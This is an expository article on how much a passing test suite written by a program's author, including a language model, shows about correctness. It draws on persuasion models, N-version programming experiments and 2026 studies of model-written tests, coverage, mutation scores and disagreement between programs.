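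A missing test can be evidence that a program is wrong even without these conditions. Suppose that the only possible fault is the missing century rule, that 60% of authors with a correct function include a valid test of the rule, and that authors with the faulty function never do. Of 1,000 suites, 280 of the 700 for correct programs and all 300 for wrong ones lack the test. Its absence therefore lowers the probability that the program is correct from 70% to 48%. This holds whether an author with the faulty function hid the failure or never thought of 1900, because both leave out the test. The size of the drop depends on how often authors with a correct function include it. If only 10% of these authors do, its absence lowers the probability only to 68%.

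In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k pieces of information, so the salesman shows the k most favourable ones. Similarly, a reviewer who has time for only four tests should expect to see the four most convincing ones that the program passes. If a leap-year function is correct, an author who knows the rule and wants to convince the reviewer would include 1900 and 2000 instead of testing only ordinary years.

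### When selection destroys information

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether an evaluator learns more from n random observations or from the n highest of a larger set of k. The evaluator knows that someone has selected the observations and allows for this. Their applications include an exam in which candidates choose which questions to answer and a clinical trial in which a biased researcher assigns the healthiest patients to the new treatment.

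Selection can help or harm the evaluator, depending on how the noise is distributed. Suppose each observation is the quantity of interest plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, very high values are rare, and the highest of many observations varies less than a single random one. An evaluator who corrects for the upward shift therefore learns more from the highest observation than from a random one. With exponential noise, very high values are more common, so the highest observation varies more and the evaluator learns less.

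The best of many speed measurements may reveal something about what a program can do, because speed varies by degree. The same inference doesn't work for pass-or-fail tests, because the best possible result is a pass and nearly every program can pass a few tests.

A pool of eight years, each with its correct leap-year answer, contains 1700, 1800, 1900, 2000, 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The function that checks only divisibility by 4 is right about five of them. If four of the eight are selected at random, the function passes all four in 5 of the 70 possible selections, so the likelihood ratio for this fault is 14. If the author runs all eight and shows only four passes, the faulty function will always produce enough passes, and the ratio is 1. The original suite consists of four years from this pool, and a reviewer can't tell from the suite which way the author chose them. Selection by a sceptic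 who knows the rule and wants to find a mistake is better than chance, because it will include a century year such as 1900, and the faulty function will always fail.

An author can influence the reviewer even without hiding any results. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant but must report the result in full. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30%, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three of every seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

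Suppose an author must choose the test suite before learning whether the program is correct, and must report the result whatever it is. The reviewer initially thinks a program is 70% likely to be correct, and accepts it if passing the suite raises that to at least 90%. A suite that catches about 74% of wrong programs is enough. Of 1,000 programs, 700 correct and 77 wrong ones pass, and the reviewer accepts them all. A perfect suite would lead to only 700 acceptances, so an author who cares only about acceptance has no reason to write a suite that catches more. A reviewer who insists on 99% forces the author to write a suite that catches about 97.6% of wrong programs.

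### The case for crediting the author's tests

In all these models, the author wants the program accepted even if it is wrong. Most authors are not adversaries, though, and they usually write tests to find out whether the program works. Many mistakes are slips rather than misunderstandings of the task, and a test written by someone who understands the task will catch them. A pass is therefore not worthless merely because a deceptive author could have produced it.

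Tests also show how the author interpreted the specification. A reviewer who cannot read code may not notice that `y % 4 == 0` omits the century rule, but can check the test `is_leap(1900) == True` against an almanac and see that 1900 was not a leap year. If the author misunderstands the leap-year rule, including this test makes the mistake easier to find than it would be with no tests.

Finally, running a suite takes little effort, so the author can correct many slips before the reviewer sees the program. The suite stays useful afterwards because a test may fail if someone later breaks the function by accident.

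All three are good reasons to want the tests, but only the first is a reason to give much weight to the pass. The second helps only a reviewer who reads the tests, and only if the author happened to test an input where the misreading matters. The third improves the program before delivery, so the reviewer should count that improvement in the starting probability.

A programmer who practises test-driven development would raise the more basic objection that the tests may never have failed. In that method, the programmer writes each test before the code and runs it to see it fail, which shows that the test can detect missing behaviour. A model that writes tests for existing code usually skips this step. If its tests have only ever passed, a reviewer has no evidence that they can fail, and writing them may have revealed nothing about the code.

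The objection is right about tests that could never fail, such as one that compares a value with itself. But seeing a test fail does not make it valid. Suppose the author first writes the test (1900, true) and runs it on an unfinished leap-year function that always returns "false". The test fails. The author then writes a function that checks only divisibility by 4, and the test passes. The author has followed the recommended order, but both the program and the test are wrong. A valid test of 1900 would rule out a missing century rule even if it passed the first time it ran. A failure shows that the test responds to the program's behaviour, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the expected answer is right.

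### What a weak reviewer can do

A reviewer who could not have written the program can still make a pass more informative. The suite that catches 25% of wrong programs lets through 225 of the 300, so a program that passes has a 76% probability of being correct. The further figures here are invented to show the size of the effects.

The reviewer can begin by checking the expected values, ideally by covering up the author's answer, working out the right one with an almanac, a tax table or a colleague who knows the subject, and then comparing the two. This takes no programming. Suppose that 60 of the 225 wrong programs come with a test whose expected answer is recognisably false, such as (1900, true). Checking the answers removes these programs and leaves 165, which raises the likelihood ratio from 1.33 to 1.8 and the probability that the program is correct to 81%. If the suite contains no input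 that would expose the error, as in the original four tests, the check finds nothing and the verdict on the program stays the same.

The reviewer should then add inputs that the author did not choose, drawn from the exceptions and limits in the specification, such as the smallest permitted value, an empty list, or a century year. The reviewer should choose them after the program is final, so that the author cannot see them beforehand. If a third of the remaining 165 wrong programs fail on these inputs, 110 are left, which raises the ratio to 2.7 and the probability to 86%. A single input can rule out many more wrong programs if the most likely mistake produces a wrong answer on it, as 1900 does for the leap-year function. If the author expected 1900 and added a special case for it, the program will still fail on 1800.

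These calculations assume that correct programs pass both checks. If the reviewer looks up the wrong answer, a correct program will seem to fail, so any disagreement is worth rechecking before rejecting the program.

The reviewer can also change the code, run the suite again, and undo the change. Replacing the body of the leap-year function with `return True` should make the tests of 2023 and 2025 fail. If every test still passed, the suite would not be testing the function at all. Smaller changes, like those in mutation testing, show more specific gaps.

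This check helps the reviewer estimate how strongly a pass supports the program's correctness, although it does not directly expose a wrong program. Suites that catch 25% of wrong programs on average might be an equal mix of two kinds, one that catches 45% and one that catches 5%. If deliberate changes usually cause failures, the suite is probably the better kind. A pass then raises the probability that the program is correct from 70% to 81%, compared with only 71% if the changes usually go unnoticed. Like mutation testing, this check does not detect missing rules, so a suite that detects every small change may still have no test for 1900.

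All three checks depend on where the reviewer's own answers come from. A reviewer who also believes that every fourth year is a leap year, and doesn't consult an almanac, will approve the test case (1900, true) and may even add it. A second copy of the model that wrote the program could make the same mistake as a reviewer.

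## Whether code and tests from one model share their errors

When code and its tests share a misreading, the tests will not catch it, however many there are. Only experiments can show how often this happens with language models, and the classic experiment on shared mistakes used human programmers.

### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's output. The method works best if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't make another's more likely. Two independent versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million.

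Some advocates also proposed using the versions for testing, by running two of them on many inputs and treating every answer they agreed on as correct. This would save working out the answers by hand. A model that tests its own program does much the same on a smaller scale, since the expected values it writes are a second attempt at the answers for a few inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program receives simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a common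 set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that independent programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

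Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the program compares numbers with limited precision. More than one programmer used the angle between three points to check whether they lie on a straight line, but forgot that it can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

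Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher or classroom does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and testing mostly remove mistakes that only one programmer makes, and leave the common ones. If so, an author that tests its own program until it passes will remove many slips, and a larger share of the remaining faults will be misunderstandings that its tests repeat.

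The experiment covered one small application, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Advocates of N-version programming criticised it, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the method may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it never works.

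### Repeating the experiment with models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 69 programs from the same specification, one for each combination of 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

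Writing the programs in different languages made almost no difference. Shape of Code reports that, of the 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, 426 caused at least two Pascal programs to fail, and the count was 424 for both Python and Rust. Ron and colleagues trace most of these failures to a few recurring faults, in places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their own experiment came from ambiguity in the specification.

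Redundancy still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, while a majority vote among three programs failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures.

This experiment used one task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 programming-contest problems with twelve models, and also compared programs from one model with programs from several. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests would share one failure on average. Programs from different models shared far more failures than independence would produce, but fewer than programs from the same model did. Some of these extra shared failures would be expected even without a common misunderstanding, because some tests are harder than others.

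Nogueira and colleagues also calculated that a majority vote among five programs would raise the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. Groups of three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement expected if their errors were independent, but groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

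These results make it likely, but do not establish, that a model's tests will contain some of the mistakes in its code. The experiments compare one program with another, but a test writer can work out the expected answer without writing a program. For example, a model that checks for leap years with `y % 4 == 0` may still write a correct test asserting that 1900 was not a leap year.

### Hiding the faulty code from the tester

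Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured whether a model writes worse tests after it has seen faulty code. They used Python tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP, which contain mostly short functions, and from BigCodeBench, which has harder tasks that often need external libraries. They evaluated five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

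Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave at least one wrong answer on the collection's own tests, and discarded any that failed more than half. For each task, they then chose the remaining program that failed the fewest tests. The experiment therefore concentrates on faults that are hard to find, and its detection rates would probably be higher for a model's ordinary mistakes.

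The models then wrote tests under several conditions. In some, a model started a new session with only the task description, only the faulty program, or both. To imitate normal work with a coding assistant, the researchers also asked for tests in the same session, after a request for code and a reply that contained the faulty program. The models could repair tests that did not compile, but could not change expected answers to make a test pass.

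A suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. The table shows, for each model, how many percentage points lower the detection rate was when the tests were written after the faulty code.

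| Model | Description and code, new session | Same session as the code | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

These differences are all statistically significant. The paper gives them as percentages, but they are consistent with the overall rates of 25% and 14% only if they are percentage points.

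The last two columns test whether better prompts solve the problem when the model can still see the code. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason about the intended behaviour before it writes the tests. Chain-of-verification asks it to write a suite and then answer questions designed to reveal its mistakes. Neither closed the gap, and asking the model to summarise the code first did no better, losing 15.5 points on average.

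Giving the model the task description as well as the code raised fault detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone. On the MBPP tasks, adding faulty code reduced detection more than weakening the description did. Konstantinou and colleagues removed details from the descriptions, made the wording vaguer or altered the formatting. Tests based on these weaker descriptions still detected 10 to 14 points more faults than tests based on the code and the full description together.

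Konstantinou and colleagues do not make clear whether each model always received a faulty program it had written itself or sometimes one written by another model. Their experiment shows that seeing faulty code makes the tests worse, but not whether a model's own code is especially harmful.

### Reaching the fault and accepting it

A suite might miss more faults because its tests lack the inputs that trigger them, or because the tests include those inputs but specify the wrong expected outputs. To distinguish these explanations, Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a suite triggered a fault. A test triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs produce different results on its input, regardless of the test's expected output.

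For the faulty leap-year function, (1900, true) and (1900, false) both trigger the fault, but only the second detects it.

Tests written from the task description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. In many cases, then, tests written with the code in view triggered the faulty behaviour at least as often but still passed. Seeing the code may help a model choose useful inputs. For example, a branch for negative numbers suggests a test with a negative number, but if the branch is wrong, the model may take the expected answer from it.

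Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the likely cause of the difference is the quality of the expected answers, although they did not check those answers one by one. The number of tests and their coverage do not explain it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more tests with chain-of-verification (7,789) than from the descriptions alone (4,374), but the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage was above 95% in nearly every condition.

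In an earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted the invalid tests that GPT-4 wrote for HumanEval by type of error. When the model was given a description and faulty code, 97.9% of its invalid tests had a wrong expected answer and 2.1% had an unsuitable input. This supports the same explanation, though for a much older model.

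### Are models misled more by their own code?

Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with eleven models on three collections of problems. For each problem, they chose one faulty program at random and showed it to all the models. Averaged over the collections, tests written from the description alone detected the faulty program 69% of the time. The rate fell to 63% when the models also saw the program, and to 42% when they saw only the program.

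The loss is smaller than in the 2026 experiment when the description is available. The two studies used different models, and Huang and colleagues did not select for hard faults, so the results do not show that newer models are easier to mislead. In the 2024 study, a model's ability to write correct code was not strongly related to how easily faulty code misled it.

Correct code had the opposite effect: when a model was given a correct program with the description, its tests detected the faulty one 78% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend generating tests from mature code to catch errors introduced later, and warn that tests generated from new code may preserve its mistakes. When a model has just written a program, it is not yet known whether the program is correct, so generating tests from it could have either effect.

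Detection was also higher with correct code in view on 41 tasks from real projects, but this evidence is weaker. The models produced valid tests for only these 41 of the 993 tasks tried. Among suites in which every test was valid, detection was 13.5% with correct code in view and 7.1% with faulty code. The difference is smaller if valid tests from all suites count, at 35.3% compared with 31.0%.

A result from Huang and colleagues seems to conflict with the idea that a model's tests repeat the errors in its code. They measured what percentage of a model's tests were valid when it saw correct code and when it saw faulty code. The two figures differed by 17.1 percentage points for code from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 for the model's own code. They conclude that a model's own code misleads it less than code from elsewhere does.

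This result concerns whether the tests are valid, not how many faults they detect. A suite can consist almost entirely of valid tests and still miss the fault, as the four original leap-year tests do. The results also vary widely around the averages, and some models' tests were more often valid with their own faulty code than with their own correct code.

Another reason the result does not rule out shared errors is that a model's own code mostly reflects how it already interprets the task. Seeing that code should therefore change its tests less than seeing code from elsewhere, which can introduce a new idea, right or wrong. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will write the test (1900, true) whether or not it sees its own function. The comparison would show no effect of seeing the code, even though the function and the test contain the same mistake.

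The two studies are therefore compatible. Showing a model faulty code adds errors to its tests. The effect is smaller when the code is its own, but its tests may already contain those errors when it hasn't seen the code. Measuring the shared errors that remain when the code is hidden would require comparing a model's tests on its own faulty programs with its tests on equally difficult faults in programs by others. Neither study reports this comparison.

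### A fresh context and another provider

Hiding the code is one way to separate a program from its tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) studied two others: starting a new session with the same model and using a model from another company. They registered their main hypotheses before running the experiment.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small Python services, each from a specification with ten requirements. One service handled documents and payments, one room bookings and one equipment loans. The builder also wrote the tests and revised its work until it judged the work complete or had used five rounds. Sion and April repeated this five times for each service.

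A verifier then wrote further tests without seeing the builder's conversation or tests. In the main condition, it first wrote tests from the specification alone. It could not change these tests after receiving the code, but it could add more. It also saw up to six small changes to the program that its tests had missed, and could write tests for those. The verifier was either GPT-5.5, from another provider, or another instance of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

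The researchers measured detection with 46 seeded faults, which are errors deliberately introduced into correct reference programs. With each fault, the program still passed a small visible test suite but failed a larger hidden one. The researchers wrote the faults for the documents service, and two other models wrote the rest.

| Who wrote the tests | What the tester could see | Seeded faults detected | False oracles |
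|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| Other provider | Specification, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

In the main condition, the same-model verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. All the improvement came from two services. On the equipment-loans service, the builder and the same-model verifiers detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

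In one example, the customer's software attaches a label to a payment so that a repeated request does not charge the customer twice. According to the specification, the label belongs to the user. A seeded fault tied it to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The builder had correctly tied the label to the user in its code but never tested this. Its tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten opportunities, while the verifier's tests caught them in six.

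The builder's final program passed both the visible and the hidden suite in all 15 runs, so the gaps in its tests are not evidence of a shared misreading. The tests failed to cover behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly. Such tests are weak protection against a later mistake, but in this experiment they did not hide an existing one. Sion and April acknowledge this limitation and write that measuring shared misreadings would require tasks that the builder gets wrong.

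In the table, a verifier that saw the code did slightly better than one that saw only the specification, whereas seeing the code reduced detection in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. The results differ because Sion and April's verifiers saw correct code, while the models in the other experiment saw faulty code. Correct code also helped the models in the 2024 study.

The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh context, because some of the improvement may come from extra effort. The verifier made a second attempt at testing, used about 126,000 additional tokens per run and received the changes that its earlier tests had missed. No condition gave the builder the same extra work in its original session.

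### The cost of false alarms

Additional tests can also reject correct programs. In the first scoring of Sion and April's experiment, a rule that blocked any program with a failing test would have blocked the correct program in 14 of 15 runs with the same-model verifier. Most of these failures came from a defect in the researchers' test harness, the software that ran the tests.

The harness called every test function without arguments, so the many verifier tests that used a standard feature for running one function on a list of inputs failed on every program, including the reference. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. In one run, the builder identified the problem and left its program unchanged. The detection figures had excluded these tests, so they slightly understated how many faults the verifiers could find. With the defect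 corrected, the same-model verifier detected 221 of 230 faults over the five runs, the other provider's model detected 200, and the builder detected 196.

After the correction, the same-model verifier still blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 runs, although only 0.7% of its tests were false. If each of 100 tests has an independent 0.7% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 50%. Many of the false tests required behaviour that the specification leaves open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the system cannot encode.

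The other provider's verifier blocked no correct program after the correction, even though 2.3% of its tests were false. This is possible because Sion and April identified false tests by running them on the reference program. Where the specification leaves something open, a test may reject the reference program but accept the builder's.

A verifier that starts from the specification can also flag these open points before anyone builds on a guess. Sion and April had deliberately left five of them in the documents service. The same-model verifier often flagged two: whether upper and lower case should count as the same outside the basic Latin alphabet, and whether a payment label may be empty. The builder never flagged either. A reviewer can settle a flagged question, but a builder that silently chooses an answer may put the same choice into both the code and the tests.

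### Which kind of separation works best

When the program may be wrong, the evidence most strongly supports hiding the code from the model that writes the tests. This improved detection for all five models in the 2026 experiment, and no prompting technique that left the code in view did the same. A fresh session is useful mainly because it makes hiding the code possible. Pasting the faulty code into a new session gained nothing, since models lost 13.2 points on average that way and about 12 when they continued in the original session.

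The evidence for using a different model to check the code is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from different models share fewer failures, which suggests that a second model would repeat fewer of the misreadings made by the model that wrote the code. Sion and April found that a verifier from another provider detected fewer faults than one from the same provider. But they compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 used only about 70,000 tokens per run, so the difference may reflect how capable or thorough each model was rather than which company made it.

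Their experiment also could not show the main benefit of a second model, because there were no misreadings for it to avoid. An example with invented figures shows how this benefit and a difference in ability might cancel out. Suppose a program contains a misreading. Another instance of the same model shares the misreading 60% of the time, and exposes it in 90% of the remaining cases. A different model shares it only 30% of the time, but is less thorough and exposes it in 50% of the remaining cases. The same model then catches 36% of such programs and the different model 35%. If there is no misreading to share, only thoroughness matters, and the same model does much better.

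The best-supported procedure for a reviewer is to have a capable model write tests from the specification in a fresh session, without seeing the code, and to keep those tests fixed. A second round with the code in view can then add inputs that the specification does not suggest, as long as it cannot change the earlier expected answers. Using a different model of similar ability for the first round is reasonable, but none of these experiments has tested this on programs that contain a misreading of the specification.

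The models in the 2026 experiment missed about three quarters of the hard faults even when the code was hidden from them. Hiding the code stops a tester from copying a wrong rule out of it, but the tester can still misread the specification in the same way as whoever wrote the code.

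## How many faults model-written suites catch

Hiding the code improves the tests on average, but a reviewer still doesn't know whether a particular suite is one of the better ones. Researchers find out by running suites on programs with known faults. A reviewer doesn't know the program's faults, so they need to measure something about the suite itself, usually code coverage or mutation score.

### Running a line and checking it

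This correct leap-year function has five lines in its body:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    if y % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if y % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return y % 4 == 0
```

A suite that calls the function for 2000, 1900 and 2024 runs all five lines, because each year reaches a different `return`. Its line coverage is 100% even if it has no assertions and so checks nothing. Mutation testing exposes this problem, for example with four mutants. The first returns `False` for multiples of 400, the second returns `True` for the other century years, the third replaces `==` with `!=` in the last line, and the fourth ends with `return True`.

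| Suite | Line coverage | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for 2000, 1900 and 2024, no assertions | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| (2024, true) | 60% | 1 of 4 |
| (2000, true), (1900, false), (2024, true) | 100% | 3 of 4 |
| The same three and (2023, false) | 100% | 4 of 4 |

Some mutants survive every test suite because they behave exactly like the original program. For example, changing 100 to 50 in a leap-year function affects only the check for years that end in 50. None of these years is divisible by 4, so the function's answers stay the same. Someone has to recognise such mutants and leave them out of the score.

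Both measures are computed on the program as written, whether or not it is correct. If the function checks only divisibility by 4, the incorrect test (1900, true) passes and is credited with every mutant it kills, just as a valid test would be.

Model-written suites often score low even by these measures. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) evaluated tests that three models from 2024 wrote for all 393 classes of six Java projects. With a plain prompt and up to five rounds of repair, the suites covered 50% of lines and killed 34% of mutants. Four specialised tools, running on the same generation of models, reached at most 42% of lines and 28% of mutants. Many tests had to be removed before scoring because about 20% did not compile and about 43% did not pass.

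### Coverage, mutation score and real bugs

A 34% mutation score matters to a reviewer only if it predicts how many real faults a suite will catch. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) tested this on 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that includes the faulty and repaired code for each bug. The study used eleven models, two of them both with and without reasoning, for 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite from the faulty version of every method and one from the repaired version, giving 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests in all. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

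Zhao and colleagues then drew 100 methods at random, averaged the scores of their suites, and noted the share of bugs detected. They repeated this 1,000 times and calculated how closely the scores and the detection rate moved together. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call values below 0.4 weak and values above 0.7 strong. For suites written from the repaired code, the correlations with bug detection were:

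| What they compared | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from all models together | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Draws from a single model | mostly below 0.2 | below 0.4 |
| Averages of the 13 settings | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same, with ten tests per suite | 0.86 | 0.83 |

(Branch coverage is the share of the outcomes of "if" statements and similar choices that a suite exercises.)

Models whose suites score higher on average also catch more bugs on average, so a team choosing a test-writing model can use either measure. The scores are nearly useless to a reviewer who wants to know whether one suite is stronger than others by the same model. Each setting produced only one suite per version of a method, so suites by the same model differ mainly in which methods they test. The weak correlation means that a bug is hardly more likely to be caught in a method whose suite has high coverage.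 Coverage might still distinguish a thorough suite from a careless one for the same method, but this experiment did not test that.

The number of tests is no better as a guide. Across all the draws, its correlation with mutation score was only 0.03.

These results describe tests of working code, which developers want as protection against later mistakes, but a reviewer of new code doesn't know whether it works. When the models wrote their tests from the faulty version, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, even between models. For example, one method should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, but the faulty version returns "false" when Java stores them as different types. Given this version, a model wrote a test that expects "false" for two copies of "abc", though it expected "true" when given the repaired version. The test written from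 the faulty version runs the faulty line and raises the coverage, but it passes, so it doesn't detect the bug.

Mutation testing can't be applied to a suite that has tests failing on the current code. A tester would first have to remove those tests, including any that expose the bug. Chu and colleagues report a finding by Mathews and colleagues that tools that automatically remove failing tests can also discard the ones that reveal defects.

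Earlier researchers were more sceptical about both measures. Inozemtseva and colleagues in 2014, and later Papadakis and colleagues, found that much of the correlation disappeared once all suites had the same number of tests. They built their suites by drawing tests, mostly written by people, from a whole project's pool. A larger draw runs more code and catches more bugs because it contains more tests. In the newer experiment, each suite was written for one method, and Zhao and colleagues think its size mainly reflected how many tests that method needed. They also suggest that a model's assertions depend more than a developer's on the code being tested. The strong correlations appear only in the comparison between models, which the earlier studies did not make in this form, so the old and new results conflict less than they seem to.

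The newer study covers only Java and one way of prompting. Defects4J is also public, so some models' training data may include its bugs and fixes.

### What the suites leave out

A list of unchecked behaviour would help a reviewer more than a percentage. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) compiled such lists for 895 Java functions selected from the most complex 5% of a large code collection. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder 30B each wrote tests using four strategies: a plain request, a request to plan first, a plan followed by one round of feedback on surviving mutants, and Panta, a tool that repairs and extends tests by itself.

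This made 14,320 attempts, of which 10,329, or 72.1%, produced tests that Shi and colleagues could use for the analysis. The other 3,991 attempts ended as follows:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The test did not compile | 1,437 |
| The test failed, crashed or timed out | 1,384 |
| Panta produced a placeholder that tests nothing | 1,073 |
| Unclassified | 97 |

In 623 of the failed runs, an assertion contradicted the original function, which the experiment treats as correct. Qwen3-Coder accounted for well over half of the unusable attempts. Its failure rate was 65%, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4.

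Shi and colleagues first checked which inputs the usable tests supplied. The tests almost always tried both values of a true-or-false input, with coverage above 93%. They included an empty text or list in only 39% of the cases where the input's type allowed one, a missing value ("null" in Java) in 35%, and a negative number in 24%. These three kinds of input made up three quarters of the cases on the list.

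The experimenters next changed the paths through the code, one construct at a time, and checked whether a test caught each change. The tests caught about one in ten deletions of the contents of a "catch" block, which handles errors in Java. They caught 31% of removals of a "default" branch, which handles every value the programmer did not list.

The assertions themselves were better. When a test reached a "return" and the experimenters changed the returned value, an assertion caught the change 84% of the time. When they substituted a different type of error, an assertion caught it in 62.5% of cases. Results were weakest for objects with several fields. When the replacement object had default values in its fields, the tests caught the change in only 53 of 163 cases. Many tests apparently checked that an object was returned but not what it contained.

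The main weakness is therefore the choice of inputs and paths. Planning can reduce it, as GPT-5.4 included null in 33% of the relevant cases with the plain request and 66% when it planned first. Error handling remained a problem. Even with feedback on surviving mutants, its tests detected only 13% of the emptied "catch" blocks. Complexity doesn't fully explain the weakness, because negative and empty inputs were also among the most neglected in a comparison set of 700 simple functions.

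These percentages don't measure the share of real faults missed. A missing null test is harmless if the specification forbids null, and the analysis could not determine the value of 29% of the inputs in the test code. The lists are also derived from the program's code. For a leap-year function that checks only divisibility by 4, the list would include zero and negative years but not 1900, because nothing in the code refers to centuries. A reviewer can use the list to choose additional inputs, but has to check the specification to find rules the code omits.

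### When a trusted answer is available

Adding test inputs helps only if someone knows the correct outputs. In their survey, Chu and colleagues describe this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, as unsolved for model-written tests. In one evaluation they cite, wrong or contested assertions, rather than crashes, caused 85.5% of the failed runs. In another, the tests executed every statement of the function CRC_GEN but contained no correct assertions.

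Wrong expected answers also make test failures hard to interpret. Shang and colleagues, another group in the survey, trained several models specifically to write tests. Their best model detected 8 of 163 bugs from Defects4J, and only 0.74% of its failing tests, about 1 in 135, revealed a bug. The model was small by current standards, but its results show why a reviewer cannot assume that every failing test indicates a fault in the program.

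Researchers who test models on standard tasks can avoid the problem because each task comes with a reference solution. They need to invent only the inputs and can take the correct outputs from the reference. EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues published in 2023, used this method to strengthen HumanEval, whose 164 tasks had fewer than eight tests each on average. A language model proposed some inputs, and a program then varied them, for example by changing values or reordering lists. When the number of tests grew about 80-fold, the share of tasks that GPT-4 appeared to solve fell from 88% to 76%, which means that about one in seven of the programs that had passed the original tests was wrong.

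The original tests were written by people and were valid. The faulty programs passed because there were too few tests, which is the simpler of the two ways to miss a fault. The result is several model generations old and doesn't measure today's error rate, but because of it many researchers stopped treating a pass on a small suite as proof that a solution is correct.

### What disagreement between programs proves

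A reviewer without a reference solution can ask the model for several programs and compare their outputs. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what such a comparison can prove. They define two probabilities for a task:

- The error E is the probability that a program from the model gives the wrong output on a randomly drawn input.
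- The incoherence I is the probability that two independently written programs from the model give different outputs on such an input.

The theorem is that I ≤ 2E, where I is the probability that two outputs differ and E is the probability that an output is wrong. If two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2E. Half the disagreement rate, which can be measured without knowing any right answers, is therefore a lower limit on the error rate.

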